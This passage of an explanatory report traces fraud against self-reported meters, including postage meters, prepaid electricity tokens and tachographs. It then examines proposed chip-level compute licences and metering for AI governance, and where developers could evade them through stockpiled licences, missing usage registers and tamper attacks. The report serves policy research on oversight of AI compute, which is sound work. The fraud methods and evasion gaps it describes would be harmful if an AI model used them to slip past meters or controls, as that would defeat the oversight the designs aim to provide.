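The final rule defined a high-volume operator as one that used more than $12,000 of postage a year. The new schedule required fewer inspections in total, but a provider that missed one now had to pay for any resulting losses. USPS could also demand more frequent visits in special circumstances.

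Operators lost some protection too. Previously, postal inspectors needed a federal search warrant or the provider's help to remove a suspect meter, and they seldom had enough evidence for a warrant. The new rules let them remove the meter on suspicion alone. USPS also required an examination of any meter that had gone three months without a top-up. Three commenters asked for six months, but USPS replied that the longer interval would delay the discovery of tampering.

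### Retiring the old meters

USPS first planned to modify the 636,000 vulnerable meters over four or five years, but then decided that modification was not enough. It withdrew approval of the R-Line in January 1995, and in June 1996 it decertified every mechanical model and banned new ones. A USPS manager explained in a memorandum that all mechanical meters had inherent security problems.

GAO's follow-up in September 1996 found that about 750,000 mechanical meters still had to be replaced by 2000. Companies that prepared mail for other businesses had to replace theirs first, by March 1997, because they handled large volumes and had been involved in some of the worst frauds. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported deadlines of December 1997 for other meters attached to mailing machines and March 1999 for the rest. USPS eventually withdrew 776,000 mechanical meters.

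GAO also found that record-keeping had improved. USPS had moved paper meter licences from storage boxes at post offices around the country into a national database. It had also built a database of lost and stolen meters, and by checking samples of mail against it had already found several "lost" meters that were still printing postage. However, the programme office was still short of staff. An Inspection Service official said that a system to compare mail volume with revenue would be ready by the start of fiscal 1997. Whether or not that system was finished, the Federal Register notice of December 2000 still described USPS's ability to detect fraud with conventional meters as limited.

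The next stage in that notice was to retire 131,426 electronic meters that postal clerks topped up by hand. These were fewer than one in ten meters but accounted for 29.8 per cent of meter revenue. USPS preferred remote top-ups because the provider's computer checked the meter's control total at each purchase, which amounted to an inspection. Remote top-ups also removed the need for the keys that post offices kept losing. Large mailers objected to the fees and to losing the option of taking a meter and a cheque to the post office when a job came in late. USPS referred them to electronic payment and did not change its plan.

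USPS's *Plan for Secure Postage Meter Technology* (2002) describes a further stage. Remotely topped-up meters that still used letterpress printing had to be withdrawn by the end of 2006, but models that disabled themselves if the operator did not top up in time could remain in use until the end of 2008. The planned replacement of insecure meters therefore took almost 14 years from the withdrawal of the R-Line, even though USPS could refuse any letter stamped by a decertified meter.

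### Signed indicia

New meters could resist tampering but could not stop someone from copying an inked mark. USPS had hired Carnegie Mellon University, where Tygar, Yee and Heintze worked, to help with the next generation of meters. Tygar and colleagues say USPS took the main features of its signed barcode from their design. A copied barcode still carries a valid signature, but if it contains the destination, the copy is useful only for mail to the same address.

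The signature makes fraud detectable, but the paper notes that cryptographic indicia "provide no security unless mail is inspected". Scanning all 165 billion pieces of mail a year was not practical at the time, so the paper proposed scanning random samples. Each barcode carries a running count of the items its meter has printed. If scanners read one letter in every 100, the counts on successive sampled letters from one meter should differ by about 100 on average, and no count should appear twice.

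The sample also gives an estimate of the meter's total output. Suppose the scanners sample one letter in 100 and read 50 from a particular meter in one month. The meter should have recorded about 5,000 items. If its account shows only 2,000, the scanners should have read about 20 of its letters, and chance is very unlikely to explain the other 30. This is a form of reconciliation, which USPS could not do in 1994. Sampling works best against high-volume fraud, because a mailer who cheats on a few letters may never appear in the sample.

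USPS published draft specifications in July 1996, and more than 50 companies sent representatives to a meeting about them that month. Meters with signed indicia arrived in 2000, and according to *Monitoring and Metering*, all US postal facilities had the scanners to read them by 2006. Inspectors can use the signed postcodes to check that a letter is on a sensible route from its stated origin, which makes it harder for a bribed clerk to slip in mail marked as coming from elsewhere. The protection is weaker at national borders because postal services often cannot verify one another's indicia. According to the textbook, border crossings are where a bribe would now be most useful.

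Anderson concludes in the same chapter that digital postage meters "have brought real benefits". He says they allow much better control than inspectors had with paper records of mechanical readings, and let postal services track volume and profitability down to local level. He gives no figure for fraud after the change, so his judgement rests on the new system's capabilities rather than a measured fall in losses.

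### Loss figures since then

USPS does not appear to have published a loss figure for digital meters comparable to the 1993 estimates. Its recent figures concern other kinds of postage. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Issues Identified with Counterfeit Postage* (2025) estimated that counterfeit package labels cost $82.5 million between April and August 2025. USPS management accepted $48.9 million of this and called the rest an upper bound. A second alert from the office, *Emerging Counterfeit Label Trend* (2026), estimated losses of $46.3 million from another type of fake label in the four months to February 2026. It also listed a separate finding on payment-account fraud with a monetary impact of $1.8 billion. The office's *Counterfeit Stamps* (2026) estimated a further loss of more than $349 million in fiscal 2026.

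None of these sums measures meter tampering, so they cannot show whether digital meters reduced fraud. They do suggest that counterfeiters can make a lot of money without tampering with a meter's register. At least for packages, they also rest on better evidence than the 1990s estimates. The auditors searched USPS's tracking records for packages with no paid postage and found 10.7 million with one type of fake label in one year. USPS managers replied that they had been able to detect those labels all along but had limited ability to remove the packages from the mail.

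## The record of other meters kept by the people they measure

The postal evidence comes mostly from one country and one kind of device, so it may not be typical. People who would gain from a wrong count have also kept other meters, including steam-engine counters, prepaid electricity meters and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. These examples extend the record over about 250 years.

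### Watt's counter

James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged many Cornish mines by how much pumping their engines did. The counter in the Science Museum Group's *Watt's engine counter and framed diagram* dates from 1775 to 1785. It was a locked box fixed to the engine's beam, and a pendulum inside advanced a set of counting wheels as the beam rocked.

Mine owners reportedly objected that the counter treated a short stroke of the engine as a full one. A short stroke lifts less water, so the owners were paying for pumping they had not received. Locking the counter could not settle this dispute, because the owners were objecting to the unit of measurement. Boulton and Watt counted strokes because strokes were easy to count, but the owners wanted water removed from the mine.

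### Prepaid electricity meters

In the 1990s South Africa set out to bring electricity to its townships, where many homes had no address and the people in them had no credit rating. Billing them was impractical, so they had to pay in advance. The national power utility, Eskom, describes in its *Prepayment History* how it worked with the company Conlog on a common way to send credit to every manufacturer's meters, which became the Standard Transfer Specification (STS). Ross Anderson, who consulted on the project, reports in *Monitoring and Metering* that 68 million meters in 98 countries used STS by December 2019. The STS Association's *Global Footprint of the Association* gives a more recent count of over 75 million meters in 100 countries.

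The customer pays at a shop, at a cash machine or online, and receives a 20-digit number called a token to type into the meter. The token is an encrypted instruction, for example to add 50 kilowatt-hours of credit. Every meter has its own key, which the vending system calculates by encrypting the meter's identity number under a master key, so a token made for one meter does not work in another. But anyone who obtains the master key can make tokens for every meter whose key was calculated from it.

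Each token must also work only once. To prevent replay, it carries an identifier that records the minute it was created, and the meter uses this identifier to reject tokens it has already accepted.

Early meters had many faults. One make stored only the serial number of the last token, so customers could reuse older ones. Another accepted copies of tokens it had already refunded. Vending staff found they could set the price on one make so low that the credit would last almost for ever. The most expensive fault made one meter jump to maximum credit when the supply voltage fell. Young people in Soweto noticed and learned to cause voltage drops, which credited a whole neighbourhood at once. Nobody had specified a low-voltage test. The manufacturer had to remove and reprogram 100,000 meters and almost went bankrupt.

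People exploited all of these faults without breaking the encryption, mostly after finding them by accident. USPS's requirement that postal devices withstand abnormal voltages therefore seems sensible.

### Checking token sales against the cable

A customer can also wire a switch across the meter so that some electricity flows around it. The meter then correctly counts only the electricity that still passes through it. To detect this, utilities put another meter on the feeder, the cable that supplies perhaps 30 houses, and compare its reading with the tokens sold to those houses. Engineers call this statistical balancing, and it is a form of reconciliation, the check that USPS could not perform in 1994.

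Suppose the feeder meter records 12,000 kilowatt-hours in a month when the houses bought tokens for 10,000. Somebody may have stolen the other 2,000, or customers may have used tokens they bought earlier. Meter readers also lie about when they took their readings. Anderson found the comparison useful for giving investigators leads and checking the utility's bookkeeping, but not for much else.

Johannesburg's utility, City Power, has the same difficulty with newer technology. *City Power's electricity theft crackdown faces data problem* (Mawson, 2026) reports that its "non-technical losses" came to R3.96 billion in 2024/25, or 20.85 per cent of the electricity it billed. These losses include theft and bypassed meters, as well as faulty equipment and billing errors. City Power has audited 40,000 customers who had switched to prepayment and were not buying tokens, and it now wants to monitor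 purchases in near real time. Experts warned that the monitoring software could flag suspects, but that City Power would still need an audit to distinguish theft from a legitimate change in buying.

### The balance inside the vending machine

The first vending machines stood in local shops and worked offline, so each one held the master key for its neighbourhood. Thieves stole some of them and sold tokens, which the meters accepted because the machines had made them with the right keys. To stop such a "ghost vendor", the utility generally had to change the key in every local meter.

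The designers responded by giving the token vending machine a prepaid balance, somewhat like a postage meter's. The security chip that guarded the keys also stored the balance, which fell with each sale. When the shopkeeper banked the takings, the operating company sent a number that topped it up. Provided the chip resisted tampering, a thief could sell only the credit left in the machine, so the utility knew the most it could lose from each machine.

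Utilities later replaced most of these machines with central servers. Eskom introduced its online vending system in 2008 to stop the ghost vendors, according to MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached*. Investigators later found that someone had breached the new system and generated illegal tokens in bulk, and Eskom suspected its own staff. Eskom (2025) announced in September that it had dismissed some of the employees implicated and reduced the fraud to "very low levels", but it gave no figure.

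A year later, Eskom said in its annual report that it still could not reliably measure its exposure because it did not know how many illicit tokens existed or how many of them customers had already used (quoted in Mawson, 2026, *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft*). This suggests that the central system had no cap comparable to the balance in the old vending machines. Centralisation removed the machines that thieves had been stealing, but it also meant that one breach could affect far more meters. Eskom now uses data from smart meters, which report back over a network, to find illicit tokens after customers load them.

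### The 2024 rollover

The token identifier counts minutes from 1 January 1993 and has 24 binary digits, so it can count 2²⁴ minutes (about 16.8 million), or just under 32 years. The count returned to zero on 24 November 2024. The STS Association explained that meters would then reject every new token as an old one.

The designers had considered an extra digit in the early 1990s. But a 20-digit token holds only 66 bits, so they would have had to count in steps of two minutes, which would have made it awkward to sell several tokens for one meter at the same time. Instead, they made a change of key reset the counter. This is safe because a token made under the old key no longer works. The new serial number that USPS required for a reinitialised postage meter has a similar purpose.

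Every meter therefore needed a new key. South Africa had about 12 million meters, and Parliament of South Africa's *COGTA committee concerned about looming deadline* (2024) reported that more than 300,000 still needed resetting three weeks before the deadline. Three days after the deadline, Eskom (2024) announced that it had converted its entire customer base. It presumably meant that it had converted its own records, because only about 5.5 million of its 7.25 million customers were buying electricity under the new key.

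About 1.7 million of the rest were "zero buyers", who bought no electricity from Eskom. BusinessTech's *What happens if you miss Eskom’s new prepaid meter deadline* describes them as people who bought from ghost vendors or had bypassed or tampered with their meters. There had been 2.1 million zero buyers, and Eskom credited the changeover with turning about 400,000 of them into paying customers. Namibia converted 314,084 of its 329,347 meters, or 95 per cent, according to The Brief's *ECB completes 95% of Token Identifier rollout* (2025). Nobody appears to have published a worldwide total.

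The rollover unintentionally served as an audit, because customers who used their meters honestly had to come forward or lose the ability to add credit. But a household that had bypassed its meter could ignore the deadline and still have electricity. Anderson had also expected the new keys to make the remaining stolen vending machines useless.

### Tachographs

European law requires most heavy lorries to carry a tachograph, which records driving time, mainly to limit the hours a tired driver can spend at the wheel. A broken postage meter stops its operator from sending mail, but a lorry still runs with a broken tachograph. A driver who wants to exceed the permitted hours therefore gains as much from a failure that looks innocent as from a device that under-records.

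Britain's transport department funded Anderson's *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998), which examined a European plan to replace paper charts with smartcards. He began with a Vehicle Inspectorate survey of 1,060 convictions, 854 of drivers and 206 of the firms that operated the lorries.

| Type of offence | Drivers | Firms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Procedural, without tampering | 68% | 71% |
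| Interfering with the power or signal to the device | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the device itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices and similar | under 1% | under 1% |

A common procedural fraud involved two drivers based at opposite ends of a ten-hour route. They met halfway, swapped lorries, put in fresh charts and drove home. The charts suggested that each driver had stopped for the night at the halfway point. Each tachograph had correctly recorded its lorry's movement, but the drivers had misrepresented who was driving.

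These percentages describe the offences that inspectors could prove, which may differ from those that drivers committed. Only six convictions involved radio-controlled devices, but intelligence reports suggested that the devices were spreading and that inspectors could seldom find them. Anderson wrote that hard figures on manipulation were not readily available, so he gave the consensus among informed people in Britain, which was that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of drivers offended persistently and about half offended occasionally.

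He predicted that the digital system would do little about procedural fraud. It would also discard much of the detailed speed history that inspectors used to spot implausible journeys. A driver could destroy an incriminating smartcard, blame a malfunction and drive legally for 15 days without one.

By 2020 he had seen the results, and wrote in *Monitoring and Metering* that "the move from analogue to digital wasn't an improvement". Officials largely agreed. They said they could detect an unrealistic journey about as well as before, but the devices used for cheating had become harder to find. Nobody had collected figures comparing fraud on the two systems, so this verdict rests on experience. In 2020 it was also too early to judge the "smart" tachographs with satellite positioning that new lorries have had to carry since June 2019.

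Encryption protected the signal between the gearbox sensor and the recorder, so cheats fed false movement to the sensor, which then encrypted the false reading. Making it dangerous to disable the tachograph did not always deter drivers either. One manufacturer put the anti-lock brakes on the same fuse as the tachograph, and many drivers disabled both.

Anderson thought enforcement mattered more than the technology. British police check a sample of logged journeys against number-plate cameras, while German systems compare tachograph data with fuel, delivery and payroll records. Foreign drivers caught in Britain often failed to appear in court, until the law changed in March 2018 to let officers issue roadside fines for past offences shown in the records. Fines rose nearly tenfold, but the increase does not show whether drivers began to obey the rules.

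Anderson judges digital postage meters more favourably than tachographs, possibly because the verifier handles the envelopes. A lorry journey leaves only scattered traces that someone has to collect.

### The off switch as a target

Smart electricity meters introduced a danger from outside the home because they contain a switch that the utility can operate remotely. The switch is there mainly so that the utility can move customers with unpaid bills to prepayment without a court order or a home visit. Britain planned to replace its 47 million existing meters with smart ones, according to *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post announcing a paper of the same name by Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria.

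In that paper, Anderson and Fuloria imagined an attacker who takes over the central control system, orders every meter to cut the supply and then changes the meters' keys. The utility could not switch the power back on, and electricians would have to visit millions of homes. A hostile state might do this during a crisis, or a criminal might threaten to do it for ransom. A faulty software update could have the same effect.

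The obvious remedy is an emergency "on" switch in each home, but customers could use it to avoid paying. Anderson and Fuloria proposed narrower protections:

- Taking over another company's meters would need the agreement of more than one company, or of a company and the regulator.
- Backup keys would stay offline, for use if someone stole the main ones.
- The regulator's equipment would limit takeovers to a few thousand customers a day.
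- Customers would get about 14 days' warning of a move to prepayment, and a small reserve of electricity once their credit ran out.

Anderson and Fuloria also pointed out that removing the "off" command would not remove the danger, because an attacker could raise the price of electricity until the customer's credit ran out. Anyone who can drain the balance of a prepaid device or block its top-ups can likewise stop it. Anderson and Fuloria described a risk but cited no case in which it had happened. Britain nevertheless added security mechanisms to its smart meters in the mid-2010s, in what Anderson called a panic.

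### How far these cases generalise

Much of this history depends on Anderson, who helped design the electricity standard, advised on tachographs and wrote the textbook that covers both. He chose his examples to teach engineers what goes wrong, so meters that worked without incident are probably underrepresented. Eskom's troubles since 2024 are useful partly because the evidence for them comes from other sources.

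The cases are good evidence of where cheating tends to occur. Electricity customers wired around their meters, and lorry drivers swapped vehicles. Insiders appear to have helped make tokens at Eskom, much as a former Pitney Bowes employee topped up meters illegally. Such different devices are unlikely to share these weaknesses by coincidence, so a designer of a new meter would be wise to look for them before assuming that a stronger seal will solve the problem.

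These records are poor evidence of how often people cheat. Convictions depend on what inspectors can prove, and utilities' loss figures mix theft with error. Eskom's totals are also hard to reconcile: TechCentral reported an estimate of about R23 billion in revenue lost to theft in 2024, while the company's accounts put all non-technical losses at R7.07 billion for the financial year to March 2025. Cheating saves a household money on electricity or a haulage firm a driver's wages, but an AI developer hiding a training run might be protecting an investment of billions of dollars. There would also be only a few such developers, each able to hire experts, so Eskom's 1.7 million zero buyers offer no basis for estimating how many developers would cheat.

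## Published designs for a compute allowance on AI chips

No company appears to have put a prepaid usage meter on an AI chip, so there is no service record to compare with those of postage or electricity meters. The evidence consists of design papers, a few commercial products with similar parts, and draft laws on related mechanisms. A design paper can show that the parts of a scheme fit together, but testing whether it resists cheating would require a working chip and someone trying hard to cheat it.

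Two reports from January 2024 set out the basic idea. In one, published by CNAS, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from operating if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a current operating licence that the rules required. The other, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described a version called offline licensing. Both reports dealt largely with US export controls on AI chips. A smuggler would get little use from a stolen chip that needs regular licences to keep working.

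O'Gara and colleagues follow Kulp in dividing offline licensing into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The licence is a signed message that permits a particular chip to do a set amount of work. The meter tracks the work, and the throttling action limits the chip when it has no valid licence.

A throttled chip could slow down overall or lose one ability, such as fast memory transfers, rather than stop completely. Ansari reports that in RAND's version an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 per cent of its computational performance. At that rate, 10,000 chips would do the work of about 100, which is of little use for training a frontier model, but an honest owner whose renewal came late could still run basic checks. A postage meter without credit stops printing altogether, and the most detailed published designs for chips take the same approach.

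### The firmware design, step by step

Petrie's 2024 paper describes what he considers the simplest possible version. It needs only new firmware, so a chipmaker could add it to chips it has already sold. The meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, mainly because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track time in use. The licence is a small file that gives the number of cycles allowed, the chip it is for and its own ID number. The chip then works as follows:

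1. When the chip powers on, it completes secure boot and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence carries its own device ID, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the amount is reasonable, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, asks for a new licence and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used and then adds the amount to its remaining allowance.
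5. The chip works normally while the allowance falls with each clock cycle.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The fourth step follows the same cautious order as the USPS rule that a meter must change its registers before it signs an indicium. If the power fails partway through, the operator loses an allowance but can't use the licence twice, because it is already marked as used. The check for a reasonable amount, which would reject a negative number, mainly guards against the regulator's mistakes, since nobody else should be able to sign a licence.

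Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. If we assume the chip runs at a steady 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), a figure that is not from the paper, the licence lasts about 6.8 days. At 1.2 GHz it would last 9.6 days.

In the earlier example, 10,000 chips took about 29 days to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. At 1.7 GHz, each chip would run 4.25 × 10¹⁵ cycles in that time and need five such licences, so the whole cluster would need 50,000. If the regulator refused every renewal after each chip's first licence, the run would stop with less than a quarter of its computation done.

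A postage meter checks that its balance covers the postage before printing, so it never stops halfway through a letter. The chip can't measure a training run's compute use in advance, so it stops when the allowance runs out, even in the middle of a run. Petrie suggests storing several licences on each chip to avoid needless interruptions.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, which suits data centres that keep their chips off outside networks for security. The owner can collect the device IDs and send them to the regulator through a web portal or by email, perhaps with details of the owner, the location and the purpose. The regulator signs the licences and the chipmaker distributes them.

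### Which postal parts are missing

The table compares the parts of a postage meter with their nearest counterparts on a chip. Several of the meter's parts have no counterpart in Petrie's 2024 design, which he kept minimal so that a chipmaker could deploy it quickly.

| Postage meter | Nearest counterpart on a chip | In Petrie's 2024 design? |
|---|---|---|
| Descending register | Remaining allowance | Yes, but the chip loses it at power-off |
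| Ascending register | Cumulative usage report | No; the chip records only which licences it has used |
| Control total | Work done plus allowance left | No |
| Top-up message | Signed licence | Yes |
| Serial number | Device ID | Yes |
| Watchdog timer | Licence expiry date | No; a licence lasts until the chip uses it |
| Lock-up when registers disagree | Comparison of several usage readings | Optional |
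| Response to tampering | Tamper evidence or self-destruction | Optional |
| Refund of unspent credit | Return of unused allowance | No |

Without an ascending register, the chip can't report how much work it has done in total. The regulator can add up the licences it has issued, but this gives only an upper limit, because the chip discards any unused allowance whenever it loses power. An upper limit is enough for a regulator that wants to cap use, but it is less helpful to a treaty partner who wants to know how much computing took place.

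The chip also lacks the check that a control total provides. It stores no second total to compare with the remaining allowance, so a false increase would create no mismatch. The regulator might notice that a busy chip had stopped requesting licences, much as USPS examined meters that had gone three months without a top-up, but an idle chip also stops requesting them.

Petrie suggests a partial substitute, in which the chip could take several measurements of its use, for example from different hardware clocks, and discard the rest of its current licence if they did not match. Discarding the licence is harsher than the postal lock-up, which preserves the customer's balance for an inspector, but the operator loses at most one licence.

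The missing watchdog timer leaves another gap, because unused licences have no expiry date. O'Gara and colleagues write that a licence "would expire" once the chip has done the permitted work, however long that takes. An operator with ten unused licences of the example size could keep a chip running for 68 days after the regulator stopped issuing more, or switch the chip off for a year and then use the ten licences. A postage meter, even with a full balance, would stop within the period set on its timer, which could never exceed 366 days. Petrie recognises the danger of stockpiling and suggests that regulators demand a signed report that a chip has used its old licences before granting more. This would limit the stockpile, but the licences in it would still have no expiry date.

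The chip is simpler because it does not keep its unused allowance through a power cut. Keeping it would require memory that the chip could rewrite but an outsider could not. A chip that restarted one day into the example licence would lose 5.8 days of approved use. Smaller licences would reduce the loss, but the operator would have to renew them more often.

Petrie rates tamper protection as only of medium importance, whereas USPS made it compulsory. He gives priority to stopping cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips, because a frontier training run needs that many. An operator who uses expensive equipment to alter one chip gains only that chip, but a single altered postage meter could serve a whole mailing business. This argument holds only while alteration stays slow and costly, because an operator who learned to do it reliably could repeat it across a data centre.

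He considers only two features essential: protected firmware that can't be rolled back to an older version, and memory that an attacker can't easily modify. Nvidia's public description of its H100 implies that the chip has both, but doesn't include how much protected memory is free for recording licences. On that basis, he estimated in 2024 that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. He also recommended that outside researchers attack the design before anyone relied on it.

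### Thousands of small meters inside the chip

Firmware is quick to change, but a firmware scheme has a few places where one successful physical attack could defeat it. Petrie's 2025 paper instead proposes building thousands of "security blocks" into future chips. Each block is a small circuit that holds its own usage allowance and controls something the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the work and the chip's results become useless.

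Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. Like the postal watchdog timer, it works even if someone hides the chip and shields it from every signal.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits around them, whereas attackers usually need only one success. Petrie aims to withstand a secret project with a budget of $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats withstanding an openly hostile state as a more ambitious goal.

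Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie also proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip, including some that use no cryptography, so that a single mathematical breakthrough or design error would not unlock them all.

Supplying the licences could be more of a burden. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences a day for every block. The authoriser would have to issue two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Every chip would also need a fresh set after each restart, because the blocks accept only licences made for their latest request. A network interruption could therefore stop legitimate work. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days, which brings back the trade-off USPS faced when choosing how long a meter could run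 between audits.

The blocks keep thousands of descending balances but still have no ascending register to record a lifetime total. The design therefore works as a switch but gives an inspector no usage record to read.

### A separate processor in a sealed case

The proposal closest to a postal security device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary chip called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read all the instructions and data passing between them. It could also sign reports about them and, if its owner or a regulator had set it up to, enforce rules on what the AI chip did.

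This arrangement could supply the postage-meter features that the firmware design lacks. According to Ansari, FlexHEG can track the FLOP a chip has performed without double-counting, which would provide a cumulative record, and can enforce licences that expire after a set time. Expiry by date needs a clock that the operator can't alter, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the guarantee processor's requirements. It also suggests certification similar to FIPS 140-3, a later version of the federal standard that USPS used for its meters.

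FlexHEG puts the chip doing the computation in the same enclosure as the processor that counts it, whereas USPS's open systems left the printer outside the postal device's seal. If the enclosure held, the operator would have less opportunity to run computation without it being counted.

But a powerful chip is harder to seal than a small accounting module. O'Gara and colleagues point out that AI chips need intensive cooling, and that engineers may be unable to reach a sealed chip to repair it. False alarms could also be a serious problem in large clusters. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. Under FlexHEG, the response to an intrusion can include blowing tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip, so at that rate the operator could lose a tenth of its chips every year. A postage meter that detected tampering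 also stopped working, but it kept its registers and an inspector could examine it.

Ansari adds that one guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published figures for how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor. FlexHEG's designers said they were confident that some variant would work, but that early versions might be less secure and support only simpler rules.

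Another option, which Ansari takes from the RAND report, is to adapt the performance counters already on chips such as the H100. These counters record activity including operations, memory accesses and power use, and a chipmaker could add a limit set by a licence. This would be the cheapest approach, but Ansari considers it the weakest against cheating because engineers built the counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. He suggests using the counters to regulate cooperative companies domestically and keeping sealed guarantee processors for agreements between states.

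### What companies have already sold

Intel On Demand, the pay-to-unlock scheme for certain Xeon server processors, came closer to a licensed meter than any other commercial product in this literature. According to Intel (2022), the processor could produce a "meter certificate" containing its inventory number and a set of counters. One was an "ever incrementing" count of the time the processor had been powered up, normally in seconds, and others counted the use of particular features. The processor could also sign a fingerprint of the memory that held these readings, so someone elsewhere could check them.

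The main counter closely resembles an ascending register. It is four bytes long and would take about 136 years to fill at one count a second, so it should avoid a rollover like the one that affected prepaid electricity meters in 2024.

Intel's meter certificate has no field for a remaining balance. David Box's Linux patch for reading the certificate, which Shevchenko (2022) reviewed on the kernel mailing list, links the readings to a "consumption model", meaning payment according to use. The meter could support billing for past use, which made it more like James Watt's engine counter than a prepaid postage meter. A separate licence unlocked the features.

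The scheme seems to have ended. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's code repository in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* says the scheme was available on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors but is absent from Xeon 6, and attributes its likely end to unpopularity. Intel's experience shows that a chipmaker can ship licences and signed usage counters in a commercial processor. It is poor evidence that they are secure, because a customer who cheated Intel would have gained some extra processor features, not the ability to train a forbidden model.

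Nvidia set another precedent in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards to reserve them for gamers. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to program, because a licence meter counts all work, while Nvidia's restriction had to recognise a particular kind. Like Intel's scheme, the mining limit shows that chipmakers will restrict hardware they have sold when it suits their business. O'Gara and colleagues note a similar commercial motive in AI, since some customers breach Nvidia's terms by linking gaming chips together for training instead of buying the more expensive data-centre models.

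### How close the designs are to working hardware

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale of readiness. Inspectors could visit data centres today, and regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records. Software that estimates a chip's location needs more engineering but no fundamental research. On-chip metering and built-in off-switches are at the third level, meaning they still need research and development. A scheme that requires several parties to sign before a training run can start is at the lowest level, "speculative".

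Metering therefore ranks near the bottom, and Ansari counts it among the least mature of the mechanisms that a treaty would most need. He based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. A chipmaker might have an unannounced prototype. Still, Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take only three months, yet two years later Ansari found no working prototype in the literature. That may reflect a lack of demand as much as technical difficulty, because no law requires such a meter and customers have little reason to ask for one.

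Location checking has advanced further. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. The method times a chip's replies to distant servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, there is a limit to how close a chip can appear to be. A usage meter has no comparable outside limit on a false count.

CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure hardware. Ansari adds four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If companies started in January 2027, coverage would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Operators would meanwhile keep buying chips without meters. A firmware update is attractive mainly because it could reach existing chips, but it is also the design most exposed to physical attack. CNAS proposed starting with firmware, then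 making chips show evidence of tampering, and only later trying to make tampering impossible.

These mechanisms may need to be developed quickly. Ansari warns that they depend on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration might not last much longer than the development work would take.

### The American chip-security bills

Congress has been considering controls on AI chips, but the main proposal, the Chip Security Act, concerns where the chips are rather than how much they compute. Legislators introduced it in May 2025 to prevent smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated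 text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the act and two other export-control measures. Both chambers still had to vote on the text.

Representative Huizenga's June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be a physical inspection, a statement from a trusted company or an electronic location check, none of which needs a usage meter. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, including those in American developers' data centres.

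The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the government to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". An allowance that halts the chip at zero would seem to fit that description. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The amendment's wording is weaker, since it does not ban such devices or stop Congress from requiring them in another law.

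Industry has resisted even the location checks. Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, as saying that Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster's account concerns only location tracking, so it is not evidence that Nvidia considers a secure usage meter feasible.

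The bill's inspections may also be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls them "periodic" but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an operator might have time to move incriminating equipment. USPS avoided this problem by letting inspectors arrive unannounced.

One provision of the June amendment could still produce evidence that the metering papers lack. It would require the Commerce Department to study stronger chip-security methods within two years, then annually for three years. The department would have to assess how vulnerable each method is to tampering and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat it at scale.

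## What a cryptographic top-up requires, in a meter and in a chip

A remote top-up for postage or computation passes through the device's operator, who would gain by copying it, increasing its amount or using it on a second device. Pitney Bowes had a practical solution for postage by 1981. The licences proposed for AI chips have the same problem, but the simplest chip design lacks the permanent balance that later made the postal solution so easy.

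### Credit by telephone

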